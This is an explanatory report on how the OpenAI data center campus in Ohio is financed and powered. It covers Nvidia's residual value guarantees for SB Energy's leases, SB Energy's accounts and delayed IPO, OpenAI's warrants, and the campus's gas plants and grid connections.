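Nvidia (2026) signed a separate "Residual Value Guaranty" for each lease it supports, using the form it attached to its August quarterly report. If OpenAI defaults on a lease, Nvidia chooses what happens to the building. It pays some running costs in the meantime and makes up the difference if the building then brings in less than an agreed minimum. Nvidia blacked out the loss formula and nearly every number, so outsiders cannot calculate what it would owe.

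### When the guarantees take effect

Nvidia signed the guarantees in August 2026, but each takes effect only when its lease begins. Nvidia expects to complete the first of the nine guaranteed phases in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. The essay it published with the deal gives a range of 2028 to 2030 for all nine. The guaranteed amount rises as each phase opens, then falls over that phase's 20-year lease as OpenAI pays rent. Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

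Nvidia's exposure may never reach the full $105 billion, because the amounts guaranteed for the early phases start to fall before the last phases open. If nine equal phases opened at even intervals over two years, and the amount for each fell in a straight line to zero over 20 years, the total would peak at about $100 billion in 2030 and drop to about $47 billion by 2040. The real schedule is not public. If it works like a home mortgage, the total will fall more slowly in the early years.

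The form covers a default that occurs after a lease begins but before the building meets all its completion conditions, so a lease can apparently begin before those conditions are met. After such a default, the landlord must finish the building as if the lease were still running and Nvidia were the tenant. Nvidia owes nothing for lost value until the landlord has done so. If the landlord decides that finishing the building makes no commercial sense, the landlord and Nvidia can agree to abandon it, which ends the guarantee.

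SB Energy and its lenders therefore carry the construction risk. After an early default, they would have to keep spending on a building without a tenant before they could claim anything for its lost value. They might also disagree with Nvidia about whether the building was finished, and Nvidia blacked out the clause for settling such disputes.

### What counts as a default

The landlord can call on the guarantee if OpenAI's tenant company becomes insolvent, or if it fails to pay certain costs due under the lease before the grace periods run out. In both cases, the landlord must also have the right to end the lease and intend to do so. Other breaches, such as poor maintenance, do not trigger the guarantee.

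SB Energy must intend to end OpenAI's lease in order to collect from Nvidia, so it cannot collect and keep OpenAI as its tenant. If OpenAI missed several months of rent and SB Energy preferred to wait, Nvidia would owe nothing for the building's lost value. But SB Energy does not have to end the lease before collecting. US bankruptcy law generally stops a landlord from ending a bankrupt tenant's lease without a court's permission, so a rule requiring SB Energy to end the lease first could have made the guarantee useless if OpenAI went bankrupt, which is the case lenders fear most.

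Nvidia can also cover a missed payment before it becomes a claim. The landlord must notify Nvidia of any default and accept payment from it as if OpenAI had paid. Nvidia has no duty to pay at this stage, but it might choose to because covering OpenAI's rent during a short cash shortage could cost much less than a full claim. At the rent estimated above, one building costs about $96 million a month.

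Each guarantee covers one lease, so a missed payment on one building would not by itself trigger the other guarantees. An insolvency would probably affect all nine buildings at once, because they depend on the same parent company.

### Nvidia's five options

After the landlord reports a default that meets these conditions, Nvidia has a fixed period to verify it and must pay specified costs during that time. The length of the period and the list of costs are not public. The landlord cannot end the lease until Nvidia has chosen one of five options.

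| Nvidia's option | What happens to the building | What Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia, or a company it names, becomes the tenant | Amounts due on the takeover, but nothing for lost value |
| Have it relet | The landlord looks for a replacement tenant | Probably any shortfall, if the new rent is too low |
| Have it sold | The landlord puts the property on the market | Any shortfall between the proceeds and the guaranteed minimum |
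| Let the lease end | The landlord gets the building back without a tenant | Probably the building's loss in value |
| Defer | Nvidia waits for up to a year and can pick another option at any time | Specified costs during the wait |

"Probably" marks an inference, because Nvidia blacked out the detailed terms of every option except deferral.

If demand for computing were still strong, Nvidia would have good reason to take over the lease. As of July 2026, it had already committed $20 billion to data center leases of about 15 years that it expects to pass on to other companies. It could do the same in Ohio with a cloud company that needed the space. But if it found nobody, it would owe the rent itself, about $10 billion a year for all nine buildings at the estimated rate.

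Deferral would help most in a temporary slump. If the specified costs include the full rent, waiting a year would cost Nvidia about $1.15 billion per building. That could be worthwhile if it kept several data centers from being sold when few companies were buying.

These choices give Nvidia a lot of control over property it does not own. SB Energy might want a quick sale to repay its lenders, while Nvidia might want to wait for a tenant that would buy its chips. SB Energy may have some say, since the form also mentions the landlord choosing to relet, but the conditions are not public.

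The Next Web, drawing on a filing Nvidia made on 17 August, describes a stricter sequence in which SB Energy must first try to relet the building at the same rent and then try to sell it, and Nvidia pays only any remaining shortfall. It also lists the five options. The two descriptions are compatible if the relet option requires SB Energy to attempt a sale when no tenant will pay the old rent.

### Minimum value, covered loss and the cap

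The guaranteed minimum value is the amount that Nvidia's guarantee supports for a building at a given date. A schedule in the contract sets this value in advance, so nobody has to appraise the building after a default to determine it. According to the form, the value is made up of costs related to the data center, power and transmission. It is therefore closer to a share of the project's cost than to a forecast of the building's sale price.

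The guarantee averages roughly $25 billion per IT-gigawatt, more than the $20 billion or so per IT-gigawatt that SB Energy expects to spend on its data centers. Power and transmission presumably explain much of the difference. If the guarantee schedule starts near that average, it could protect most or all of the money lent for a newly finished building, even though it covers only part of OpenAI's obligations over 20 years.

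The covered loss is what Nvidia owes for a building that has lost value. Rooprai and Bautzer describe it as the gap between the guaranteed minimum value and what the owner can recoup by re-leasing or selling the building. If the result is negative, Nvidia owes nothing.

The contract's discount rate is also blacked out. A discount rate converts future payments into a single value today, so the landlord and Nvidia probably use it to value the rent from a replacement tenant. If a new tenant agreed to pay $500 million a year for 15 years, for example, that rent would be worth about $5.2 billion today at a rate of 5 percent but only $3.8 billion at 10 percent, so Nvidia would owe $1.4 billion more at the higher rate.

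Within the $105 billion total, each guarantee has its own liability cap, taken from the same schedule as the minimum value. Nvidia could pay more than a building's cap after a default, because some of the running costs it pays do not count toward the cap and a blacked-out clause contains an exception. In its accounts, Nvidia still gives $105 billion as its maximum exposure for the campus, so the extra payments are probably small or fall within the overall limit.

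### An example for one building

The following example uses invented sale prices. It also assumes that the loss formula is the simple gap that Rooprai and Bautzer describe.

Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee averages $11.7 billion for each of the nine phases. Suppose that this amount is both the minimum value and the cap for one building, that OpenAI becomes insolvent soon after the lease begins, and that Nvidia chooses a sale. Before Nvidia pays, the landlord collects $1.5 billion from OpenAI's parent and from insurance for lost rent. Under the contract, those recoveries reduce the cap dollar for dollar, to $10.2 billion.

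| Billions of dollars | Strong sale | Weak sale | Almost no buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum value | 11.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Sale proceeds after transaction costs | 12.5 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| Covered loss | 0 | 4.7 | 11.0 |
| Cap after recoveries | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Nvidia pays | 0 | 4.7 | 10.2 |
| Nvidia pays if the formula also deducts recoveries | 0 | 3.2 | 9.5 |

In the weak sale, the lower cap makes no difference because the loss is well below it. The landlord would then receive $7.0 billion from the buyer, $4.7 billion from Nvidia and $1.5 billion from the recoveries, which is more than the guaranteed minimum. The hidden formula probably prevents this by deducting recoveries from the loss as well. The rule for later recoveries supports this reading, since the landlord must give the $1.5 billion to Nvidia if it collects the money after Nvidia has paid.

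Nvidia's payment depends on the date of the default as well as the sale price. If OpenAI defaulted ten years later and the minimum value had fallen by half, to about $5.8 billion, Nvidia would pay nothing after a sale at $7.0 billion.

If all nine buildings failed early and each brought in $7.0 billion, Nvidia would owe about $42 billion before deducting recoveries. But selling nine large data centers in one rural county would probably push the price down, so multiplying one building's result by nine understates the risk.

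### Does Nvidia back the rent or the buildings?

Nvidia supports part of each, according to its essay on the deal. The payments it can owe are running costs due under the lease, but the list of covered costs is blacked out. After a default, the landlord can ask Nvidia for these payments only once OpenAI's security deposit and any reserve account for loan payments are empty.

A data center's value to a landlord comes almost entirely from the rent it can earn, so when Nvidia pays for a loss in value, it partly replaces the rent that OpenAI will no longer pay. But Nvidia has not promised to pay OpenAI's rent for the rest of the 20 years. After it pays the covered loss and any outstanding costs, it has no further obligations on that building.

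### How a guarantee ends

If OpenAI pays its rent throughout, each guarantee ends 20 years after its lease begins. It ends sooner if OpenAI terminates the lease, provides substitute security or reaches a specified credit rating. If OpenAI defaults, a replacement tenant with a specified credit rating also releases Nvidia, so a default doesn't always lead to a claim for lost value. The form lists three more events that end the guarantee, but they are blacked out.

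The credit rating that OpenAI would need is blacked out too, and Nvidia describes it in its accounts only as "satisfactory". An investment-grade rating would be a natural choice, since OpenAI lacks one, but the threshold could be higher or lower.

The rating rule could leave lenders unprotected if OpenAI's credit later weakens. Nvidia's obligations end automatically once OpenAI reaches the rating threshold, and the public text has no provision for reviving them if the rating falls. If OpenAI qualified in 2031, lost the rating in 2035 and defaulted in 2036, SB Energy would have no claim on Nvidia. A blacked-out clause may prevent this, for example by requiring OpenAI to hold the rating for several years.

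SB Energy can also sell a building before the guarantee ends. It can either transfer the guarantee along with the lease or keep the right to any payments from Nvidia. If it keeps that right, the buyer must give up any claim to the payments, so Nvidia never has to pay twice.

### Nvidia's claim on OpenAI

If Nvidia pays anything under the guarantee, OpenAI has agreed to reimburse it, according to The Next Web. Nvidia can recover the money only from OpenAI's tenant company and its parent. It has no claim on the building or on SB Energy, and it cannot collect until the landlord has received the covered loss in full.

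As The Next Web points out, a claim against an insolvent OpenAI would not be worth much, and insolvency is the most likely reason for a large payment. But the claim would still protect Nvidia if a solvent OpenAI stopped paying for a building it no longer wanted. OpenAI would owe Nvidia whatever part of the bill Nvidia covered, so it would gain little by stopping payment.

### What Nvidia gets in return

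In exchange for the guarantee, Nvidia gets exclusivity at the campus. Nvidia's accounts mention no fee, although a guarantor normally charges one. The form refers to a separate, non-public letter agreement that sets out what Nvidia receives for signing, so a fee or other benefits are possible. Nvidia's purchase of SB Energy shares is a separate transaction.

Exclusivity could be worth more to Nvidia than the guarantee could cost it. Huang forecasts $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue from filling the guaranteed buildings once. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75 percent, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products. At that margin, it would keep $112 billion to $150 billion of the forecast revenue before research, other operating expenses and taxes, which is more than the guarantee's $105 billion cap.

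The gain from the guarantee itself is smaller, because OpenAI would have bought many Nvidia chips anyway and installed them elsewhere. But Nvidia would receive much of the revenue early, when OpenAI first fills the buildings, while the guarantee would cost it money only if OpenAI later failed. That advantage would shrink if Nvidia lent OpenAI the money for the chips, because an early failure could then leave Nvidia with unpaid loans as well as payments due under the guarantee.

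The 20-year exclusivity period may outlast the guarantee. If OpenAI earned the required credit rating in 2031, Nvidia would no longer carry any risk on the buildings. The fixed 20-year period suggests that Nvidia would still keep exclusivity, but this is unclear because Nvidia blacked out the text that follows the exclusivity clause.

Exclusivity could also hurt Nvidia after a default. The clause applies to the building, so a replacement tenant would have to use Nvidia's equipment too. This would rule out companies that wanted other chips, which could lower the rent or sale price. A lower price would increase Nvidia's payment. Nvidia could presumably waive the requirement if it became too expensive.

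### The option on the rest of the campus

Nvidia can exercise its option on the remaining 3.75 IT-gigawatts in phases and at its own discretion, so it can see how construction, the chip market and OpenAI's finances develop before it takes on more risk. OpenAI and SB Energy can't count on Nvidia to guarantee that capacity, because Nvidia is most likely to decline when lenders are most worried about OpenAI.

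Nvidia had apparently not extended its support by late October. *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (International Business Times, 2026), which covers the figures Nvidia released with its November results, still puts the Ohio share at $105 billion.

Jensen Huang, who publicly argued for the deal as chief executive, will not decide on the option. He resigned on 11 November, according to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to regulators, and the board appointed the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive while it looks for a successor. The existing guarantees still bind Nvidia. Kress has said that the company will remain selective about future financing, International Business Times reported, but a permanent successor may be the one to decide on the option.

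### The cap compared with Nvidia's finances

Nvidia could afford to pay the full $105 billion at its current level of profit, though it would have to raise some of the money or pay over several months.

| Nvidia's accounts | Amount | $105 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' equity, 26 July 2026 | $229.0 billion | 46% |
| Cash and marketable debt securities, 26 July 2026 | $56.6 billion | 186% |
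| Cash flow from operations, six months to 26 July 2026 | $74.4 billion | 141% |
| Net income, quarter to 26 July 2026 | $59.7 billion | 176% |
| Net income, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $65.3 billion | 161% |

The cap equals about five months of Nvidia's profit at the October quarter's rate, or eight and a half months of its operating cash flow at the first-half rate. Nvidia could also free up money by cutting dividends and share buybacks, on which it spent $28.1 billion in the October quarter. At that rate, suspending both for a year would free up enough to cover the cap.

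These comparisons use 2026 profits, but Nvidia's exposure will be greatest around 2030. The relevant figure is how much Nvidia would be earning if OpenAI failed. If OpenAI failed only because it lost customers to competitors, those competitors would probably keep buying Nvidia's chips. Kress estimated in November that the major frontier AI labs would provide about 15 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2026, EconoTimes reported. That share may understate Nvidia's dependence on the labs, since they also rent Nvidia chips from cloud companies.

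A general fall in demand for AI would be much worse, because Nvidia's profits would drop just as the guarantees came due. Nvidia also has larger commitments to meet first. As of July 2026, it had promised its suppliers $279 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion a quarter earlier, of which $267 billion is due by January 2029. It can cancel or reschedule some of those agreements, but a slump in 2028 could leave it paying for parts it could not sell while the first Ohio guarantees were taking effect.

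Nvidia's total guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion between the July and October quarters, according to International Business Times. The Ohio guarantee stayed at $105 billion, while guarantees for other partners grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Ohio still accounts for 89 percent of the total, so most of Nvidia's guarantee risk depends on a single tenant.

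## What the campus costs and who finances each part

No company has published a budget for the campus. In June, The Information reported a cost of at least $500 billion, including the computers. Figures from other sources add up to about $545 billion, nearly two-thirds of it for computing equipment.

| Part of the campus | Cost | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | about $350 billion | The Wall Street Journal in July, citing unnamed sources |
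| Buildings and site | about $157 billion | SB Energy's estimate for all its data centers, scaled to Ohio |
| Gas power plants | $33.3 billion | Department of Energy announcement |
| Transmission lines and substations | $4.2 billion | AEP Ohio announcement |
| Total | about $545 billion | Sum of the four |

The $350 billion figure has the weakest source of the four. Nvidia was reportedly discussing financing that amount of OpenAI's chip purchases, and the equipment may cost more or less.

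The figure for the buildings, about $157 billion, is also an estimate. SB Energy expects to spend $173 billion on data centers over roughly six years, according to Quartr. Ohio accounts for 91 percent of the capacity, so the estimate assigns it 91 percent of the spending. If the $173 billion includes SB Energy's payments for AEP Ohio's power lines, the table counts up to $4.2 billion twice.

### Checking the chip figure

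One way to test the $350 billion figure is to take the revenue Nvidia expects from filling the first 4.25 IT-gigawatts once and scale it up to the whole campus.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue from 4.25 IT-gigawatts | $150 billion | $200 billion |
| Divided by 4.25, for one IT-gigawatt | $35.3 billion | $47.1 billion |
| Multiplied by 8, for the whole campus | $282 billion | $376 billion |

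The reported $350 billion falls within this range and is about $44 billion per IT-gigawatt. At Nvidia's ratio, the campus would hold about 2.8 million of its processors. Nvidia would receive $100,000 to $133,000 for each processor, including the networking and other Nvidia equipment around it.

A second forecast implies a lower figure. Nvidia could earn $600 billion by 2030 from selling OpenAI 16 gigawatts of computing, including all of the Ohio campus, according to Rooprai and Bautzer. That is $37.5 billion per gigawatt, or $300 billion for Ohio. But OpenAI would also need to buy other equipment, such as data storage, from other suppliers, so $350 billion is a reasonable estimate for one full set of equipment.

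With Nvidia's range in place of the $350 billion, the total for the campus runs from about $477 billion to $571 billion.

### Are the power plants in the $500 billion?

The June report gave the cost at current prices for "chips, labor, power and other inputs", so it is unclear whether the power plants were included. Subtracting $350 billion for chips from $500 billion leaves $150 billion, close to the estimate for the buildings alone, which suggests the plants were not included. But if the chips cost only $282 billion, the plants and power lines would fit within the $500 billion.

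The plants and lines make up about 7 percent of the $545 billion. SiliconANGLE writes that SB Energy and OpenAI plan to build the $33 billion power plant, but under the plan Japan would fund it, and SB Energy does not expect to own it. OpenAI and SB Energy therefore do not have to raise the $500 billion between them.

### Why the total depends on the number of years

The $500 billion includes only one set of chips, but OpenAI will probably replace them several times during a 20-year lease. Nvidia gives the same revenue range for each generation of chips. The next table assumes that every full set costs $350 billion and that the buildings, plants and lines need no major replacement.

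| Sets of chips over 20 years | Spending on chips | Total for the campus |
|---|---|---|
| One | $350 billion | $545 billion |
| Two, replaced after 10 years | $700 billion | $895 billion |
| Four, replaced every 5 years | $1.4 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

The price of later generations of chips is unknown, and OpenAI could upgrade some buildings and leave older chips running in others. The buildings open between 2028 and 2032, so OpenAI would also spread each round of purchases over several years. If it replaced the chips every five years, it would start with the first building in 2033, a year after SB Energy finished the last building.

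Adding OpenAI's rent to these totals would count the buildings twice, because OpenAI repays SB Energy for them through the rent. The rent would come to an estimated $390 billion over 20 years, which also has to cover SB Energy's interest, operating costs and profit. Rent and chips together would cost OpenAI about $740 billion with one set of chips or $1.8 trillion with four, plus any electricity that the rent does not cover.

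### Who pays first, who lends and who repays

| Part of the campus | Who pays first | Who lends | Who repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | OpenAI, or an owner that rents them to OpenAI | Not announced; Nvidia was reportedly discussing financing in July | OpenAI |
| Buildings and site | SB Energy | Probably banks and bond investors | OpenAI, through its rent |
| Transmission lines and substations | SB Energy, for lines that AEP Ohio builds | Not announced | Probably OpenAI, through its power payments |
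| Gas power plants | Japan (planned) | Not settled | Probably OpenAI, through its power payments |

Several companies and governments split the cost of the campus, which reduces what each must raise at the start, but repayment for every part depends mainly on OpenAI. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia's guarantee replaces some of the lost payments, but it does not cover OpenAI's chip purchases.

### Buying the chips

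At Nvidia's prices, equipping the first 800 megawatts would cost $28 billion to $38 billion. OpenAI will need most of that equipment around 2028, so it still has time to arrange financing. It could pay from its own funds, borrow against the chips, or rent them, possibly from Nvidia.

Borrowing against chips is harder than borrowing against a building because chips lose their value much faster. A lender would want its money back within a few years, so OpenAI's payments would be higher.

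Nvidia may be able to bring in other lenders. The week before the Ohio signing, it joined six large financial institutions, including the investment firm BlackRock, in launching platforms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure, Rooprai and Bautzer reported. The platforms could finance equipment for Ohio, but there is no public commitment to do so.

### How SB Energy plans to pay for the buildings

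SB Energy had not settled its financing when OpenAI signed the lease. People with knowledge of the matter told Rooprai and Bautzer that the company would first decide how much equity to raise from shareholders, who are repaid only after lenders. The equity could come from SB Energy's initial public offering of shares (IPO) and directly from SoftBank. SB Energy would then borrow the rest, probably through project loans and possibly through bonds.

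The borrower repays a project loan from the income of the one project that secures it. In Ohio, the borrower would probably be the company that owns a particular building. If the rent stopped, the bank could take the building but would usually have little or no claim on SB Energy's other property. Bonds spread the lending among many investors, who can trade them.

SB Energy has financed a data center with bonds once, on a far smaller scale. In May 2026 a subsidiary sold $999 million of bonds to large investors to finance the 50-megawatt Cosmos site in Austin, according to Milbank (2026). The bonds were "high yield", meaning rated below investment grade. The sale was SB Energy's largest project financing up to then, and the Ohio buildings would cost about 157 times the amount it raised.

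The Austin borrowing equals about $20 billion per IT-gigawatt, roughly what SB Energy expects its data centers to cost on average. Investors may therefore have financed nearly all of the Austin site, although a small data center can cost more per megawatt than a large one. The tenant is a SoftBank affiliate, so the sale is weak evidence of what lenders would accept from OpenAI.

Lenders usually want the owners to put in some of their own money. If they required 20 percent, for example, SB Energy would need about $31 billion of equity for the campus. At 7 percent, interest on the remaining $126 billion would be $8.8 billion a year, compared with estimated rent of nearly $20 billion a year once every building is open. Lenders might accept less than 20 percent because of Nvidia's guarantee.

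SB Energy does not need all of this money at once. An average building would cost about $9.3 billion, and the owners' 20 percent share would be $1.9 billion. Rent from the first buildings could help pay for the last ones.

### SB Energy's accounts

In its prospectus of 1 September 2026, SB Energy reported a net loss of $3.2 billion on revenue of about $139 million for the first half of the year. Nearly all of the revenue came from energy projects. Renaissance Capital lists the company as having 223 employees.

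Much of SB Energy's half-year loss did not involve spending cash. The company had given OpenAI warrants to buy its shares for almost nothing, and it records them as a liability. When SB Energy raises its estimate of its own value, that liability grows and the company records a loss. The value of the warrants rose from $3.6 billion in January to $5.5 billion at the end of June, an increase equal to about 60 percent of the half-year loss.

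SB Energy reported a loss to shareholders of $1.91 billion for the first nine months of 2026, according to Quartr. The loss included $1.2 billion from the change in the warrants' value and $594 million in stock-based pay. Without these and similar items, the loss was $117 million. Revenue for the nine months was $177 million, which means SB Energy brought in only about $38 million in the third quarter.

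The nine-month loss is smaller than the half-year loss partly because the warrants appear to have lost value over the summer. Their gain for the year to date fell from $1.9 billion in June to $1.2 billion in September. If SB Energy issued no new warrants and OpenAI exercised none, the warrants were worth about $4.8 billion at the end of September.

SB Energy's dependence on one customer is more serious than its $117 million loss, which is manageable for a company with its investors. SB Energy wrote in its prospectus that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *SoftBank's SB Energy Files for IPO* (2026). OpenAI has leased more than 99 percent of SB Energy's data center capacity. SB Energy expects its first data center rent in late 2026, but the Ohio campus will not produce any until 2028 at the earliest.

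### The investors

SB Energy raised $1.8 billion from three investors before the Ohio deal. SoftBank and OpenAI each invested $500 million in January 2026, and neither disclosed the valuation, according to Energy Connects' *OpenAI, SoftBank Invest $1 Billion in Stargate Partner SB Energy*. The investment firm Ares provided $800 million as redeemable preferred equity, OpenAI announced at the time. Ares's investment is closer to a loan than the other two, because holders of these shares are paid before ordinary shareholders and the company can or must buy the shares back later.

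Nvidia has committed $3 billion to SB Energy, in two parts of $1.5 billion each. The first is a prepaid forward contract, in which an investor pays now for shares it will receive later. Nvidia signed it on 17 August, the day of the Ohio deal, according to SentiSense's *SB Energy files for IPO backed by Nvidia's $3 billion investment*. The second is a purchase of non-voting shares when SB Energy goes public, at the same price other investors pay.

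卜's *全球最大数据中心融资遇阻！ 软银旗下SB Energy IPO延期，500亿美元估值遭质疑* wrongly reports that Nvidia cut its investment from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. The error probably arose because Nvidia announced only $1.5 billion in August, but SB Energy's prospectus includes both parts of the investment. The second payment still depends on the IPO, so a delay to the IPO also delays that payment.

### OpenAI's warrants

SB Energy gave OpenAI the warrants in January for becoming the main tenant at its Milam County site in Texas. The warrants could give OpenAI a larger stake in the company that is to build the Ohio campus, but they are not part of the Ohio lease.

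The warrants cover 3.99 million shares, according to *엔비디아·오픈AI 등에 업은 SB에너지, 美 나스닥 상장 추진* (정, 2026). OpenAI can buy the shares for one cent each, or about $40,000 in total. The warrants were valued at $5.5 billion in June, or nearly $1,400 per share. That is about 11 percent of the $50 billion valuation that SB Energy was reportedly seeking.

OpenAI cannot exercise all of the warrants yet. SentiSense reports that OpenAI gains the right to about 1.73 million of the shares when SB Energy completes its IPO. At the June value, those shares would be worth about $2.4 billion, nearly five times what OpenAI invested in January.

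A developer has good reason to offer a tenant such terms. TechRepublic argues that OpenAI's commitment shows investors that the buildings are in demand before they produce any rent. But SB Energy's other shareholders give up part of the company to a tenant that already accounts for nearly all of the company's future rent. If OpenAI failed, SB Energy's shares would lose most of their value, while OpenAI would have paid almost nothing for its warrants.

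### The delayed share sale

SB Energy had not gone public or set a share price by 19 November 2026, when it updated its prospectus. It first filed confidentially in May, according to Renaissance Capital's *SoftBank-backed power infrastructure developer SB Energy files* (2026), and published its prospectus on 1 September. It reportedly hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion that month.

The banks running the sale could not find enough buyers. Investors doubted that SB Energy was worth $50 billion or more when it had never operated a data center, The New York Times reported in September, according to 卜. SB Energy's revenue for the 12 months to June was $269 million, so a $50 billion valuation would be about 186 times its annual revenue and would depend almost entirely on rent it had not begun to collect.

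OpenAI tried to help by having its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and its head of infrastructure, Sachin Katti, discuss the Ohio project on a call with investors. Some investors took the call as a sign that SB Energy knew about their doubts. SB Energy postponed the sale to the second half of October.

On 22 October The Information reported that SB Energy might delay its IPO until December or the following year. Investors had by then become more cautious about the whole industry, so the possible delay reflects that caution as well as their view of the Ohio campus. Yields had jumped on some bonds of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, and the Australian cloud company Firmus had withdrawn its IPO, according to 金融界's *手握4300亿美元远期合同仍难打动投资者！软银旗下SB Energy考虑推迟IPO，600亿美元估值遇冷* (2026).

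SB Energy added third-quarter accounts to its prospectus in November, which suggests it still wants to go public. But even a successful IPO would pay for only a small part of the campus. The public would contribute $5 billion to $7 billion and Nvidia $3 billion, for a total of $8 billion to $10 billion, or about a quarter to a third of the $31 billion of equity in the example above. SB Energy also plans to use the money for general purposes, including its Texas data centers and energy projects, and has not reserved any of it for Ohio.

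### Borrowing so far

SB Energy has apparently not taken out loans or issued bonds for the Ohio buildings. It owed $4.6 billion at the end of September, according to Quartr, but it listed the Ohio capacity as contracted and not yet under construction. Of that debt, $1.2 billion was due within a year. SB Energy had $997 million in freely available cash and another $1.2 billion set aside for particular purposes.

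It is also arranging a general credit facility, which lets a company borrow as needed up to a limit. It plans to use the first money it borrows to repay about $473 million of older loans, so that portion would not provide new money for Ohio.

Lenders have become wary of at least one other OpenAI site. An $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, a data center campus that Oracle is developing for OpenAI in New Mexico, was trading at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar in September, 卜 reported. Investors earn a higher return when they buy a loan at a discount, so they would expect a higher return on a similar new loan. Project Jupiter has problems of its own, including a state agency's refusal to approve a gas pipeline, and it lacks Nvidia's guarantee. SB Energy should be able to borrow on better terms for the guaranteed buildings, but lenders could have the same doubts about the other eight.

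SoftBank could provide more equity if the IPO raises too little, but it lost $7.0 billion in the quarter to September, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). About $3.7 billion of that came from changes to its purchases of power equipment for AI data centers in the United States. Most of the charge was for advance payments that SoftBank could not get back, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026). SoftBank's chief financial officer, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company had rushed to secure equipment that was in short supply. The charge was more than seven times what SoftBank invested in SB Energy in January, though it is unclear how much of the equipment was meant for Ohio.

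## How the campus is to get its electricity

OpenAI expects the campus to get its first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely over lines that AEP Ohio already has. The rest needs new gas-fired power plants and new high-voltage lines. In March, AEP Ohio expected power to begin flowing to the site in 2029, which seems to refer to the new lines rather than the first 800 megawatts.

### The first 800 megawatts

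High-voltage lines already reach the site because the old enrichment plant used a lot of electricity. The groups marketing the land advertised up to 4,860 megawatts of delivery capacity, according to POWER Magazine's February article *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*. The first stage would use about a sixth of that. But the advertised figure is the capacity of the lines at the site, and the wider grid may not have that much power to spare.

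OpenAI says only the later stages need new power plants, so the first buildings will apparently run on power from plants that already supply the region. PJM Interconnection, which operates the grid across parts of 13 states, expects to be short of capacity at about the time those buildings open. Capacity is the output that plant owners commit to have available when demand peaks. PJM is arranging extra purchases to cover a shortfall from June 2028 to May 2029. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio told federal regulators in August that data centers should pay the whole cost of those purchases. If other customers have to share that cost, the first stage could raise their bills even though it needs few new power lines.

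PJM had also proposed to limit power to large new customers that do not bring generation to match their demand, which could have affected the first buildings. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, rejected most of that plan in October. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026), in the trade publication Utility Dive. The project would still temporarily use less electricity, or supply backup power to the grid, during emergencies, the Department of Energy announced in March.

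### The gas plants

The March plan called for at least 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. That would be the largest gas plant in the United States, with the output of about nine traditional nuclear reactors, according to Bloomberg's *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US’s Largest* (2026).

In October, PJM filed an agreement with FERC to study the campus, its lines and its power plants together. The project has grown to include about 10.2 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity, according to Howland's *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* (2026). The plants are to have 77 turbines, all made by GE Vernova, according to the gas industry newsletter Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026).

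The turbines would average about 132 megawatts each, well below the output of GE Vernova's largest models, so the design probably includes many smaller machines. Smaller turbines tend to burn more fuel per unit of electricity, but the campus would lose little of its supply if one broke down.

In March the department did not name a source for 0.8 of the 10 gigawatts it promised. The larger gas plan would cover that amount, so the whole supply now appears to be gas.

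The campus would need nearly all of it. PJM's filing puts the data centers' demand at roughly 9.57 gigawatts, according to a local news report, *Hearing set Oct. 27 in Jackson on 51-mile Baku-Gavin line* (Salley, 2026). In October, AEP, the parent company of AEP Ohio, counted the campus as 10.4 gigawatts of contracted demand, according to *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026).

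| Figure | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Gas generation, March plan | at least 9.2 |
| Gas generation, PJM's October filing | about 10.2 |
| Campus demand, PJM's October filing | about 9.6 |
| Campus demand, AEP's October count | 10.4 |

PJM's demand figure is 1.19 times the 8,024 megawatts of computing under contract. Cooling and electrical losses probably account for most of the extra demand. Baxtel's much lower ratio of 1.04 looks wrong.

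SB Energy's co-chief executive, Abhijeet Sathe, promised in August that the project would "generate an electron for an electron", according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PORTS Project Shows What Big Investment Should Bring* (2026). SB Energy could probably keep that promise over a full year, but not every hour. If a tenth of the gas capacity were down for maintenance, the plants would produce about 9.2 gigawatts, and the grid would have to supply the rest of what the campus would need at full load.

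The Energy Department also predicted that surplus power from the project would lower local electricity prices. The surplus would be only about 0.6 gigawatts with every turbine running, according to PJM's figures, and there would be none according to AEP's demand figure. The surplus could be larger for a few years if the power plants open before the data centers, but the data centers could also open first.

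The plants' location is also unclear. In its notice to federal permitting officials, SB Energy placed them beside the data centers on about 2,700 acres of private land in Pike County. Salley, citing PJM's filing, reports that gas-fired generation is planned near the Gavin Substation, at the other end of a proposed 51-mile line. SB Energy may have moved the plants or split them between the two places. Any plants near Gavin would need the new line to deliver most of their power to the campus.

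### Japan's money and US ownership

The US government is to own the plants because of the way the trade deal with Japan works. Japan made its $550 billion pledge in return for a 15 percent cap on US tariffs on most of its exports. POWER Magazine describes the procedure that the two governments set out in September 2025:

1. A US committee chaired by the commerce secretary recommends a project, and the president decides whether to select it.
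2. The United States sets up a separate company for the project and controls it.
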